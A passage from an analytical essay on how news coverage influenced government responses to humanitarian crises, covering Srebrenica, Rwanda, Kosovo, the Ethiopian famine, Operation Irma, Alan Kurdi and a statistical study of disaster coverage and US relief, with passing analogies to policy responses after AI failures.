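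Robinson's reading of the frames could be called subjective, since another researcher might pick out different words. This probably matters little here, because most people reading reports on the loss of a town that the UN had promised to protect would have called them critical. His judgement that policy was uncertain also has independent support. Barthe and David, who study the administration rather than the media, describe a failure to form an effective Bosnia policy that lasted from January 1993 until late summer 1995. But if policy was uncertain for two and a half years, uncertainty cannot explain why the change came in July. Something else must have triggered it, and the fall of Srebrenica itself is as plausible a trigger as the reporting of it.

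We can't observe what would have happened in July 1995 without the television coverage, so Robinson compares Bosnia with Kosovo in 1999, where critical newspaper coverage failed to move a government that had firmly decided against using ground troops. But the two cases differ in the size of the military commitment as well as in how certain the government was of its policy, because Bosnia involved a threat from the air and Kosovo an army on the ground. Either difference could explain the result. Robinson fairly called the published version a "plausibility probe", because it shows that the model can fit a difficult case but falls well short of showing that the decision would have been different without the coverage. *Media framing and foreign policy*, a 2005 study of the elite press and Bosnia, makes the more modest claim that the press may have helped turn a crisis decision-makers had hardly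 noticed into one they treated as a priority.

The coverage did nothing for the people of Srebrenica. In the days after the town fell, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 of its men and boys, some of them while CBS was leading with the story. Žepa, another safe area, fell later in July. A defender of the model can reasonably answer that heavy coverage began only when Srebrenica was already lost, and that the open decision was about Gorazde, which survived until the peace settlement in November. But the effect then looks narrow, since the coverage may have helped to protect only the people of Gorazde.

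On balance, coverage probably made the American threat come sooner and sound firmer. The evidence that it decided the matter is much weaker.

### Air power, ground troops and the price of acting

Robinson also suggested, based on Somalia, Gorazde and Kosovo together, that coverage could trigger the use of air power during a humanitarian crisis but not the deployment of ground troops. He asked for further tests, which are needed because each half of this conclusion rests on one case. Bush did send troops to Somalia, but there was too little coverage before his decision for the case to show what heavy coverage would have done.

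Bosnia provides a better comparison, because the war and the president stayed the same while the proposed response varied. The European allies had peacekeepers on the ground whom the Serbs could attack in revenge for air strikes. According to Daalder (2016), the allies would support air power only if the United States sent soldiers to share the risk, which the Clinton administration consistently refused to do. Televised atrocities preceded American threats of air strikes in February 1994 and July 1995, but American ground troops arrived only after the warring parties had signed a peace agreement.

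President Bush had made the same calculation earlier. In August 1992 the British broadcaster ITN showed emaciated prisoners behind barbed wire in Bosnian Serb camps, and the pictures caused outrage on both sides of the Atlantic. Bush demanded access to the camps for international observers. But he and his advisers had already decided that intervening would take thousands of troops and might last for years. Lawrence Eagleburger, then a senior State Department official, told Strobel that the reports "made us damn uncomfortable" but that no amount of press criticism was going to change the policy.

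The operation in northern Iraq put Western soldiers on Iraqi soil, so it does not fit a strict division between air and ground operations, and Robinson may have drawn the line in slightly the wrong place. Coalition forces were already in the region, the Iraqi army had just lost a war to them, and Turkey was willing to help, so this ground operation required unusually little effort and risk. Strobel's interviews also suggest that expected losses, above all of American lives, mattered more than the type of force.

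More generally, coverage prompts governments to take action that is easy to start and to reverse. Action is easy to start if a government can use forces, money or powers it already has without much danger to its own people, and easy to reverse if it can stop without having to undo very much. The Sarajevo ultimatum met both conditions because the aircraft were in place and NATO could decide later whether to bomb.

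The case of Irma Hadzimuratovic, a five-year-old girl, is smaller and clearer. A mortar attack in Sarajevo on 30 July 1993 left shrapnel in her spine, and a news agency reported it in three lines. Eight days later her doctor asked for help at the BBC's office. The resulting report dominated the British news, and within about 48 hours Major had organised a military airlift for Irma and 40 other patients. Another 400 people were waiting on the UN's evacuation list. Gowing records that UN staff were angry that one child had jumped the queue, but also that the UN refugee agency received offers of 1,800 hospital beds around the world as a result. It is very hard to find another explanation for the airlift, because the government had done nothing for her in the eight days before the broadcast. The airlift did not commit the government to do anything about the siege.

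None of these responses needed a new domestic law. They show that coverage can help persuade a prime minister, a president or a military alliance to act, and all three can act quickly. They provide no evidence that coverage can get a costly bill passed by a legislature.

Actions that demand little at first can, however, commit governments to more later. On 28 August 1995 another shell hit the Sarajevo market area, and this time NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs. Michael McCurry, the White House spokesman, told Strobel that the pictures had less impact than those of 1994 because people had seen such things before. He attributed the bombing to NATO's July pledge to protect the remaining safe areas with air power, which it now had to honour or lose its remaining credibility. If coverage of Srebrenica helped to produce that pledge, the coverage had its largest effect some weeks later, because governments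 could no longer comfortably break the pledge.

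## Rwanda, Kosovo and Alan Kurdi: coverage that failed or changed only words

In the spring of 1999, Kosovo received far heavier news coverage than Srebrenica had. The coverage was just as sympathetic to the victims, and newspapers criticized President Clinton's policy for several weeks, but he did not change it.

### Kosovo and a government that had made up its mind

NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999 to make its leader, Slobodan Milošević, accept American demands over Kosovo, a province whose people were mostly Albanian. Milošević sharply accelerated the expulsion of the Albanians, and television showed desperate families in refugee camps. NATO had designed the bombing to pressure Milošević, so it gave people inside Kosovo little direct protection. A debate began in Washington over whether to send ground troops, or at least aircraft that could attack the forces driving people out.

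Robinson counted more than 1,000 articles on Kosovo in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1 April and 26 May, or about 18 a day. This was over twice the rate he had found after the fall of Srebrenica. Kosovo also led the CBS evening news almost every day. During April the newspapers' coverage was critical overall, while CBS's was more mixed. The criticism reflected a widespread belief in Washington that bombing alone could not reverse the expulsions. The administration insisted throughout that the air war was working and that there would be no invasion. In late April Senator John McCain tried and failed to force an escalation through a vote in Congress. Clinton also declined to authorise the ground-attack helicopters that NATO's commander had requested.

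Robinson ranks policy certainty above framing based on a comparison of Gorazde in 1995 with Kosovo in 1999. Newspaper coverage was critical and sympathetic in both cases, but officials were still debating how to respond to Gorazde and had already decided how to respond to Kosovo. He concludes that such coverage cannot shift an executive that has decided on a course. He also calls critical framing necessary for media influence, but this comparison cannot support that claim because coverage was critical in both cases.

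The larger military commitment at stake in Kosovo remains a rival explanation. The helicopters help test it, because they are also air power and Clinton refused them while he went on bombing. But soldiers on the ground can shoot at helicopters fairly easily, so his refusal may have had as much to do with fear of casualties as with a settled policy. In a later overview for E-International Relations, Robinson gives weight to the "body-bag effect", officials' fear that coverage will turn against them once their own soldiers start dying.

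The criticism also faded before the war ended. After McCain's defeat, newspaper coverage became mixed as well, as indexing predicts, because there was little debate left in Washington to report. A government that holds firm may therefore need to withstand critical coverage for only a few weeks.

Coverage may still have helped to start the bombing. *From Pictures to Policy* (Franks, 2015) cites Babak Bahador's argument that coverage pushed the West towards war. It also cites the British general Rupert Smith's view that NATO would have used force anyway, perhaps a little later. If Bahador is right, coverage helped move governments to wage an air war but not to go beyond one.

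### Rwanda: what the public saw and what officials knew

Lyn Graybill's *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It* finds that a common explanation for American inaction during the 1994 Rwandan genocide, the absence of cameras, is mostly wrong. Graybill had expected to confirm this explanation when she began the research.

On 6 April someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Within half an hour Hutu soldiers and militias were setting up roadblocks in the capital, and they went from door to door with lists of people to kill. They murdered Tutsis and also moderate Hutus who supported a peace agreement. Between 500,000 and 800,000 people had died by July.

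Coverage was thin at first. Only two international journalists were in Rwanda, and many Africa correspondents were in South Africa for the election that made Nelson Mandela president. On 7 April ABC gave the plane crash 20 seconds, and CBS and NBC gave it 15 each. Early reports mainly covered the evacuation of Americans and Europeans, and coverage dropped steeply once they had left. It recovered in May, when correspondents arrived from Mandela's inauguration. Most of them worked from the shores of Lake Victoria, where thousands of corpses were washing down the river.

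Even so, the American networks covered Rwanda more heavily in April and May 1994 than they had covered Somalia in 1992, excluding coverage of the troop deployment that December. A simple shortage of pictures therefore cannot explain why Somalia got an intervention and Rwanda did not.

The reports were also often wrong about what was happening. They described a revived civil war between two tribes, and some said the Tutsis were winning. The *New York Times* reported that the murdered prime minister was a Tutsi, but she was a Hutu. Rwanda's government favoured the civil-war account because it discouraged outsiders from intervening. Better information was available. The French newspaper *Libération* called the killings genocide on 12 April. Roger Winter, who ran an American refugee organisation, wrote an article explaining that extremists were using ethnicity to hold on to power. Most American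 papers rejected it, and a Canadian one published it. Most news organisations took about a month to stop treating the killing as tribal warfare.

The public had seen the bodies but mostly heard the wrong explanation for them. Senior officials had much better information. In January the commander of the UN peacekeepers had sent a cable warning of a plan for genocide, which the UN shared with the American ambassador. The same month, a CIA analysis warned that half a million people might die if fighting resumed. James Woods, a Pentagon official responsible for Africa, later said that the government knew by the second week that the killing was planned and deliberate.

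The Clinton administration had also largely made its decision. After the losses in Somalia, it resolved not to intervene in Africa again on humanitarian grounds alone, and a presidential directive set tight limits on American involvement in peacekeeping. The UN voted to cut its force in Rwanda from 2,500 soldiers to 270. Two State Department officials wanted to strengthen the force instead but could not persuade their superiors. Nine members of the House subcommittee on Africa asked for an active American role "short of committing U.S. troops". When two senators urged the White House on 13 May to seek a UN force that could stop the slaughter, the president took 27 days to reply.

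Graybill doubts that accurate reporting would have changed the policy, and the evidence from Kosovo supports her. But accurate reporting might have made the policy harder to defend. In 1994, 65% of Americans said that the United States should always, or in most cases, intervene to stop genocide. During the Rwandan crisis, 75% supported humanitarian aims there, while only 43% supported trying to change the country's internal politics. By calling the genocide a civil war, reporters made it look like a political conflict, in which the public was much less willing to intervene. Reporters who described an AI failure as an ordinary software fault would similarly weaken public support for a response, even if the relevant officials knew better.

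In Rwanda, policy was fairly certain and most coverage did not criticize the government for failing to intervene, so neither condition in Robinson's model held. The case fits his model, but we can't tell from it which condition mattered more.

### Why help came in July

By 18 July a mainly Tutsi rebel army had captured most of the country and ended the genocide. Huge numbers of Hutus had fled to Zaire, where cholera spread through the camps around Goma. The evening news ran 15% more reports on these refugees than on the genocide, although the genocide had killed at least five times as many people. On 22 July Clinton announced a military airlift of food and supplies for the refugees, some of whom had taken part in the killing.

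A senior official, whom Graybill quotes from Strobel's research, explained why American soldiers went to the camps when film of bodies in the river had not provoked an intervention. The camps were "almost a made-to-order operation" in "a basically benign environment". American forces knew how to deliver water and medicine, nobody would be shooting at them, and they could leave when the epidemic was over.

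Graybill thinks the networks were again following the government, which had put the refugees on its agenda because it could help them. According to Robinson's overview, Livingston thought media pressure probably did influence this operation. The heavy coverage and the announcement came at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which of them is right. On either account, the government readily agreed to treat cholera after refusing to stop a massacre.

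Governments can send relief instead of taking more difficult action because distressing pictures create a demand to do something without specifying what. A government can meet much of that demand with the easiest action that viewers will see. Once the relief planes land, reporters have a rescue to film, and critics must explain why it is not enough. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Global Compassion* summarises a similar argument by the political scientist Clifford Orwin, who thought that Western governments in Bosnia wanted television to show their interventions but not their losses. A European official told Orwin off the record that the ineffectual half-measures of the official's own country were the policy "dictated by the CNN factor".

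The Goma airlift fits this description only in part. The genocide was over by late July, so the relief effort could not have displaced an intervention to stop it.

### The flights from Ethiopia and Sarajevo

The British response to the Ethiopian famine of 1984 is a clearer example of substitution, because the government could still have taken the costlier action. Researchers have often treated it as a strong case of the CNN effect. The BBC showed film of the famine on 23 October, and the foreign secretary announced £5 million in aid the next day. British and American officials had known about the famine for months, so the film evidently prompted the announcement.

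Franks then examined what the announcement amounted to, using internal government papers from archives and freedom of information requests. These are better evidence than interviews because officials wrote them for each other at the time and had less reason to make themselves look good. The papers show that the government provided almost no new money. Downing Street insisted on Royal Air Force flights, which the Ethiopian relief commission and charities there had not necessarily requested, and told two departments to settle the cost between themselves. A minister had to apologise to MPs after the government announced the same funds twice. Ministers refused long-term help, partly because Ethiopia was allied with the Soviet Union. They were responding above all to British voters, who within a week were sending the prime minister about 200 letters a day.

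The public reaction also set off Operation Irma, the 1993 airlift that began with the wounded five-year-old in Sarajevo. The Independent's *Random compassion* traced how it happened. The BBC's first television report brought 60 calls from viewers that Sunday evening, which its staff said was unprecedented for a weekend bulletin. Callers jammed the Downing Street switchboard, and the *Sun* offered to send a plane. The girl's doctor had already applied to the UN to evacuate her, but a UN doctor had judged her too ill to move.

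Major then offered to evacuate others, which led to a row over whom to choose. He was appalled that all but four of the 41 patients on the UN's approved list were adults. Sylvana Foa, a spokeswoman for the UN refugee agency, accused Britain of wanting photogenic children and treating Sarajevo as a "supermarket". Rescuers joked that IRMA stood for "Instant Response to Media Attention".

Meanwhile, British asylum policy stayed almost as closed as before. Since November 1992 Britain had required Bosnians to get a visa from a British consulate, and there was none in Sarajevo. Anyone who travelled to another country for a visa risked rejection for having already reached a safe place. Germany had accepted 250,000 people from the former Yugoslavia, while Britain had 5,700 asylum seekers from there. Changing the visa rule could have helped far more people than the airlift did, but the government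 would have found it much harder to limit how many came.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain Cuts Red Tape To Aid Bosnia Victims* reported that Britain's main refugee organisation called the operation an important policy breakthrough. That view had some merit, because the hospital beds that other countries offered after the broadcasts removed a real obstacle. Foa said that patients could not leave Sarajevo until a government, a hospital and specialists had agreed to take them. Douglas Hurd also fairly argued that being unable to help everybody was no reason to help nobody.

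But the sympathy did not carry over to larger decisions. Irma died in a London hospital in April 1995. That July, Major was reluctant to reinforce Gorazde despite what his private secretary called "the distressing scenes now daily on our television screens", according to government papers reported in Middle East Eye's *'Screwdriver'*. It is unclear whether the airlift replaced any larger measure, because there is little sign that Britain would otherwise have relaxed its visa rules or sent an army. But it probably made it easier for Britain to keep refusing to do either.

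### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015 a three-year-old Syrian boy, Alan Kurdi, drowned with his mother and brother as the family tried to reach Greece from Turkey. A Turkish photojournalist took pictures of his body on the beach, and by the next day they were on front pages around the world.

The war in Syria had by then killed about 250,000 people, and people following the news already knew that children were drowning in the Mediterranean. Adler-Nissen, Andersen and Hansen (2019) point out in *Images, emotions, and international politics* that the pictures added no real information about the crisis. They made people think about one child instead of a statistic, which the psychologist Paul Slovic calls the iconic victim effect.

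The best measurements come from internet searches and from a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", the spelling of the boy's name that most reports used, rose sharply within days. The fund collected about 34,000 kronor a day in the week before the photograph and 1.9 million a day in the week after, a 55-fold rise that *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* also cites. The number of donations rose more than a hundredfold.

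In the second week the daily total fell to about 400,000 kronor. By the sixth week it was about 58,000, which was not significantly different from the level before the photograph. Searches also declined over September but stayed above their August level. The need had not changed, because people kept applying for asylum in Sweden at a high and fairly steady rate.

Donors who signed up to give every month behaved differently. Their number rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none had cancelled by January. They decided once, while they were upset, and the payments continued without another decision. A law or a permanent budget can work in much the same way, which is a reason to care about what a government commits to in the first few weeks.

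Policies are harder to interpret than donations because several were already changing. The main ones, drawing on Adler-Nissen and colleagues and on a master's thesis about Germany by Lemay (2019), in *An ‘Alan Kurdi’ Effect?*, were these:

| Policy | Before the photograph | In the following weeks | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's treatment of Syrians | In August the asylum office largely stopped sending Syrians back to the first EU country they had entered | Arrivals rose from about 104,000 in August to 164,000 in September | Germany began border checks on 13 September and added restrictions in 2016 |
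| Sharing refugees across the EU | France and Germany rejected compulsory quotas in June | Both proposed them in early September, and ministers voted on 22 September to relocate 120,000 people | Relocation began in October, very slowly |
| Canadian resettlement | Alan's aunt had pleaded in vain with the government to help bring relatives to Canada | Refugees became an issue in the election campaign | The new government admitted 25,000 Syrians at first, and about 40,000 came within two years |
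| The route from Turkey to Greece | Refugees were crossing in large numbers | The crossings continued | An agreement with Turkey in March 2016 effectively closed the route |

The photograph cannot have started Germany's policy, which came before it. The asylum office wrote its instruction as an internal memo on 21 August. Somebody leaked the memo, and the office confirmed it in a tweet that the interior ministry had not expected. On 31 August the chancellor, Angela Merkel, said Germany could manage ("wir schaffen das"). Lemay compares this confusion to Robinson's policy uncertainty, and finds that ministers were worried about the number of arrivals and never set out to attract more. The picture may have helped Merkel to continue, because it reached a public that was already fairly welcoming.

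The photographs of Alan Kurdi more plausibly influenced the EU quotas. France and Germany reversed a position they had taken only in June, and President Hollande called for a fairer policy the day after the pictures appeared. But hundreds of thousands of people were moving through Europe in those weeks, and governments would have needed some way to distribute them even without the photographs.

Canada is the most convincing case. Reporters learned within hours that the family had Canadian relatives, so voters, who were about to choose a new government, could connect the death to something their current one had refused to do. Dan Hiebert, a migration scholar, told a Canadian news site that the photograph was "certainly an ingredient" in the country's changed policy, according to UBC News' *The Canadian legacy of the life and death of Alan Kurdi* (2016). Canada also lets private citizens sponsor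 refugees, and *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* cites a survey in which 83% of private sponsors said that Alan's death had influenced them very much or somewhat. People can misremember their motives, but 83% is still high. It probably helped that Canada could choose how many Syrians to fly in, whereas Germany could not easily control how many walked across its border.

Politicians later used the photograph to support the opposite policy. Under the March 2016 agreement, Turkey took back people who had crossed to the Greek islands, and the EU promised to take one Syrian from Turkey for each Syrian it returned. Promoting the deal in April, Turkey's prime minister, Ahmet Davutoğlu, said that his government's priority had been "to stop the baby Aylans from washing up on the shores". Adler-Nissen and colleagues conclude that images do not cause specific policies, because politicians have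 to connect the feeling to the policy. They studied what leaders said, which is good evidence for this claim but weaker evidence of what leaders would have done without the picture. Politicians could likewise use a frightening AI failure to argue either for licensing AI companies or for helping them outpace China.

Surveys found a similar change among ordinary people. The photograph at first increased support for liberal refugee policies on both the left and the right, but once respondents had time to think about what the policies involved, they again interpreted the photograph through their politics. Larger disasters without a comparable picture then got much less attention. According to *Brain imaging evidence*, the drowning of 700 refugees on 26 May 2016 received far less coverage and no compassionate response from politicians.

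### Syria, Gaza and Sudan

In August 2013 the Syrian government used chemical weapons, and footage of the victims, much of it from local citizen journalists, reached Western viewers. David Cameron, the British prime minister, wanted military action, but Parliament voted against it, and polls showed that the public did not want it either. Franks notes that the images still brought in humanitarian aid.

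Robinson's model does little to explain this outcome because it mainly covers how coverage affects the executive. Here the executive wanted to act and had powerful pictures to support its case, but it still lost in the legislature. The case is more relevant to AI legislation than most of the interventions are, because a government that wants a strict new law usually needs a legislature to pass it.

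In *Seeing Gaza*, Lloyd (2024) writes that live pictures and interviews from the war in Gaza brought thousands of people onto the streets, and compares this to protest against the Vietnam War. Her essay is about ethics and emotion and doesn't test whether any government changed its policy. Protests like these are evidence that people were moved, as the Swedish donors were, but a government can keep its policy despite them.

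Franks cites research from 2004 which found that Sudan and Angola received reasonable amounts of aid in years when the news media hardly covered them. North Korea did too, for strategic reasons. Coverage is therefore not necessary for official aid, and an increase in aid after heavy coverage may have other causes.

### How to tell a token response from a real one

New commitments are a much better sign of a serious government response than the date of its announcement, since token and serious responses can both come within days of a broadcast. Most of Britain's aid to Ethiopia in 1984 came from existing funds. The equivalent after an AI failure would be a new safety programme that took its staff and budget from an old one.

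Another sign is who chose the form of the help, because a response that officials designed for the cameras is likely to work badly for the people it is supposed to help. When floods hit Mozambique in 2000, Britain sent helicopters a very long way at great expense, and they arrived too late to be much use. Paying for helicopters from neighbouring South Africa would have made more sense but looked less impressive on British television.

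A serious response also usually reaches beyond the case in the news. Operation Irma did so only partly. It reportedly brought out hundreds of people in the second half of 1993, but the visa rule stayed in place. Canada admitted tens of thousands of people who had not appeared in famous photographs. For AI, the comparable test is whether a new duty covers every company with a similar system or only the one that was caught.

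It can take months to see whether governments will carry out a commitment. The EU's binding vote to relocate 120,000 people looked like a large commitment, but governments were slow to act on it. In 1992, under pressure from the public and its own party, the British government promised to take 1,000 former inmates of Serb detention camps, or about 5,000 people with their families. By the time Irma reached London the following August, about 700 had arrived.

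## Five thousand natural disasters: a causal estimate of what news does

Natural disasters happen often enough that we can compare similar ones with and without television coverage, which we can't do for Somalia or Bosnia. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm. About a year earlier a very similar storm in India had killed 250 people and also affected 40,000, but there was less competing news and the networks reported it. Two days later the US ambassador, Richard Celeste, declared it a disaster, and its victims received American relief. He made no declaration for the 1999 storm, and its victims received no American relief.

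*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) begins with these two storms and then tests whether they are typical. It covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance gave relief in 19% of them. About 10% appeared on the evening news of ABC, CBS, NBC or, from 1995, CNN. A disaster counted as covered if a story mentioned both the country and the type of disaster, between two days before it struck and forty days after.

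### Using the Olympics to isolate the effect of news

An earlier study by Drury, Olson and Van Belle found that each additional *New York Times* story was associated with about half a million dollars more in American disaster aid. Scott and colleagues point out that studies like this cannot separate cause from effect.

Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that could affect relief only by changing the coverage. The Olympic Games are a good candidate because they don't make a flood in Bangladesh any less severe, but they take up airtime that the flood might have had. If disasters during the Games get less coverage and less relief, the reduced coverage is the likely reason for the reduced relief. There were 18 Games in the period, and 448 of the disasters struck when the Games could crowd them out of the news.

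Their other instrument was news pressure, a measure of how much other news competes for airtime. They calculated it from the minutes a broadcast spent on its first three stories. Network news programmes last half an hour, so long lead stories leave less room for everything else. On 3 October 1995, a jury acquitted the former football star O. J. Simpson of murder. The first three stories took an average of 16 and a half minutes that evening, the most of any day that year, and NBC reported nothing else. For each disaster, Eisensee and Strömberg averaged news pressure over the following 40 days.

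Seasons could bias the comparison. There is unusually little news in May and June, and storms and floods are seasonal too. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore adjusted for month, year, country and type of disaster. After these adjustments, disasters that coincided with busy news were no more or less deadly than others, and affected about as many people. This is reassuring, because the method would fail if milder disasters happened to coincide with bigger news.

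### What competing news did to relief

When the first three news stories ran 2.4 minutes longer (two standard deviations of news pressure), a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief fell by 3. The Olympics reduced the chance of coverage by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6.

The effect of coverage itself follows from dividing one number by the other. Of every 100 disasters, the extra 2.4 minutes kept four off the air and cost three their relief. If the lost coverage was the only reason for the lost relief, then coverage would have made the difference for three of those four, and 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Eisensee and Strömberg also made the calculation separately for each instrument, using unrounded figures:

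| Competing news | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief | Ratio by hand | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the first three stories | −4 points | −3 points | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Olympic Games | −5 points | −6 points | 1.2 | 1.1 |

When they combined the two instruments and adjusted for the numbers of people killed and affected, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error was 25 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 points to well over 100. This is good evidence that coverage had an effect, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect was.

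The Olympic figure of 1.1 cannot be literally true, because putting 100 disasters on television cannot bring relief to 110 of them. The excess could easily be due to chance. The excess could also arise because the study counts a disaster as covered whether it got one short report or twenty. If the Games shortened coverage of some disasters without eliminating it, and this also reduced relief, the ratio would be too high. If the Olympics also pushed disasters out of newspapers, the estimate includes the effect of newspaper coverage, as Eisensee and Strömberg acknowledge. It is therefore safer to read the estimate as an effect of news in general than of television alone.

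They estimated that a disaster during the busiest news period had to kill about six times as many people as one during the quietest to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many as one on an ordinary day.

### Average disasters and borderline ones

The 68-point effect is not an average over all disasters, because coverage could not have changed whether some of them received relief. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 would have received relief without any coverage, and many small landslides would have received none even if the networks had covered them.

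The instruments measure the effect of coverage only for borderline disasters, those that make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. The tsunami would have been covered even during an Olympic final, so a disaster like that contributes nothing to the estimate. Disasters that are borderline for a news editor also tend to be borderline for an aid official, because both respond to many of the same facts, such as the death toll, so coverage plausibly matters most in these cases.

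Eisensee and Strömberg used a simpler method to put an upper limit on the effect of coverage for the average disaster. Covered disasters were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than uncovered ones. Adjusting for the numbers killed and affected reduced the gap to between 13 and 16 points. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects differences in severity that the data don't capture, such as survivors' living conditions, so the true average effect is unlikely to exceed about 16 points.

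The two figures are compatible if, for example, coverage added 70 points for borderline disasters and nothing for the rest, and a little under a quarter of disasters were borderline, which would give an average of 16. Eisensee and Strömberg also checked the pattern more directly by estimating each disaster's chance of making the news from its severity, type and location. The link between coverage and relief was strongest, at 23 points, for disasters with an even chance of coverage. It was close to zero for disasters that were nearly certain to make the news or nearly certain not to.

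This distinction helps make sense of the earlier crises. Studies will tend to find that news mattered if they look at cases where governments hesitated, like Sarajevo in 1994, and that it didn't if they look at cases where governments had made up their minds, like Kosovo in 1999. Robinson's policy uncertainty is a similar idea, but unlike the Olympic calendar, it depends on a researcher's judgement.

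### Were officials simply too busy?

The argument depends on competing news affecting relief decisions only by displacing coverage of the disaster. But a political scandal or a war that dominates the evening news might also take up officials' time, leaving them none for a flood abroad.

Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether the Olympics might have affected relief by occupying officials. When they excluded the Summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which had created political problems, the effect of the remaining Olympics on relief was just as large. They also looked at baseball's World Series, which makes few demands on diplomats. Its estimated effects on coverage and relief were very similar to those of the Olympics, but the networks devoted far fewer stories to it, and the results were not statistically significant.

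The third test excludes the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure, leaving only those in quiet and moderately busy periods. A huge story might well distract officials from a flood, but it is hard to believe that officials declare a disaster because the news is dull. In this smaller sample, news pressure still reduced coverage, and its estimated effect on relief was about the same size as before. But that effect was no longer statistically significant, so the test that best addresses the objection is also one of the least precise.

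Another reason to doubt the objection is that the US ambassador in the affected country normally declares the disaster. A cyclone there is likely to be among the ambassador's most urgent concerns, even when Americans at home are watching a murder trial. Busy officials are therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that missing coverage is the only plausible explanation, which is slightly too strong because Washington also has some say and the tests leave room for a small effect of distraction.

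A more technical problem is that a disaster story can itself be one of the first three stories, so coverage can affect news pressure as well as be affected by it. Removing every day with a disaster story from the calculation hardly changed the estimates. Most disasters that made the news were covered on only one day, so they had little influence on a 40-day average.

### Which disasters the news favoured

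If coverage wins relief for borderline disasters, then the preferences of news editors partly determine who gets help. Editors prefer sudden, visible events. Among disasters with similar numbers of people killed and affected, volcanic eruptions and earthquakes were much more likely to make the news than famines or epidemics:

| Type of disaster | On US network news | Received US relief | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
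|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The numbers in the last column are less precise than they look, though the order of the list is more reliable. The model uses the logarithm of the number killed, so small differences between types become enormous ratios. Changing the estimate for food shortages by one standard error would change the figure of 38,920 about fivefold, and the sample contained only 38 food shortages. The paper's introduction also gives the figure of 40,000 for droughts, but the detailed results give it for food shortages and a much smaller one for droughts.

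Location also affected coverage. By the paper's headline figure, a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe to have the same chance of being covered. The networks reported 18% of disasters in Europe but only 4% of those in Africa. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether this is because of physical distance or because of cultural and economic ties.

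Droughts received relief slightly more often than volcanic eruptions, although the networks almost never covered them. Infestations, mostly of insects such as locusts, received relief 68% of the time. Officials evidently had other ways of learning about need. They also paid more attention than reporters did to people who survived. A tenfold increase in the number of people affected raised the chance of relief by about ten percentage points but the chance of coverage by only three. The bias in the news therefore changed some close decisions but didn't determine which types of disaster received relief most often.

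More recent data show a similar preference for sudden events. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) examined 3,769 disasters and 466 news sources in 123 countries. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign reporting on the affected country rose by an average of 7.4%. It rose by 2.9% after technological disasters such as transport accidents and by 2.1% after wildfires, but the paper found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. A three-day window detects drought coverage poorly because a drought has no obvious first day, although the pattern was the same with a window of a week on either side. Coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than about 20 people.

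Eisensee and Strömberg found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had just covered one of the same type on another continent. This suggests that audiences and editors don't tire of similar disasters, at least over a few days.

### How small the decision was

An ambassador's disaster declaration released up to $25,000 for most of the period, and up to $50,000 from 2002. One official could make the decision with existing money and authority, without a new law or any risk to soldiers. The results are therefore consistent with the evidence from Bosnia that coverage is best at prompting action that is cheap to start and easy to stop. They provide very little evidence about expensive or contested decisions.

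A declaration could lead to larger sums. After one was made, the local mission and the US Agency for International Development decided together whether to send more, and part of the much bigger American food aid programme could respond only after a declaration. In 2002 other US agencies spent an average of four dollars on a disaster for each dollar from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. But Eisensee and Strömberg measured only whether a disaster received relief, so their result would be the same whether coverage brought a village a few thousand dollars' worth of blankets or a major relief operation.

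The study also does not establish how coverage led to relief. Viewers might lobby their representatives, or politicians might want credit for helping. Officials might take coverage as a sign that the public already cares, or it might make the public care more. All four explanations would produce the same statistics, so distinguishing between them requires asking the people involved.

### Inside the aid ministries

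More than half of the 30 aid officials whom Scott and colleagues interviewed said that intense news coverage had at some point pressured their department into giving more emergency aid. Another four found this plausible, and only three said it was impossible. Letters from the public and questions in parliament added to the pressure, but officials agreed that ministers were by far the most important source. One described a minister who announced a contribution within a couple of hours of an earthquake, before anyone knew where the money would go. Officials often had a day or two at most to find something to announce.

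This testimony is more believable than most accounts officials give of their own motives. Almost all of these officials thought it was wrong for news to influence aid, which is supposed to depend on need, so they had reason to play down the influence. They also had reason to blame ministers for it, so their account of who was responsible is a little less reliable than their account of what happened.

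The officials said, however, that news had no influence on annual allocations, which make up between 70% and 90% of a typical donor's humanitarian money. Reporters and the public took little interest in these allocations. Officials also had months to collect evidence and win over ministers, which they could not do in the two days after an earthquake. One had worked under three agency directors and three vice-ministers who had "not changed a comma" in the proposals. If this is right, even in humanitarian aid, where news coverage has its best-documented effect, it mostly influences the smaller part of the budget, which is allocated faster.

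Some departments had learned to protect themselves by paying in advance into a shared UN emergency fund, so they could tell a worried minister that their country was already helping and need not do more. This may be a sensible way to give aid, but it also shows how a government can answer a demand for action by pointing to something it has already done.

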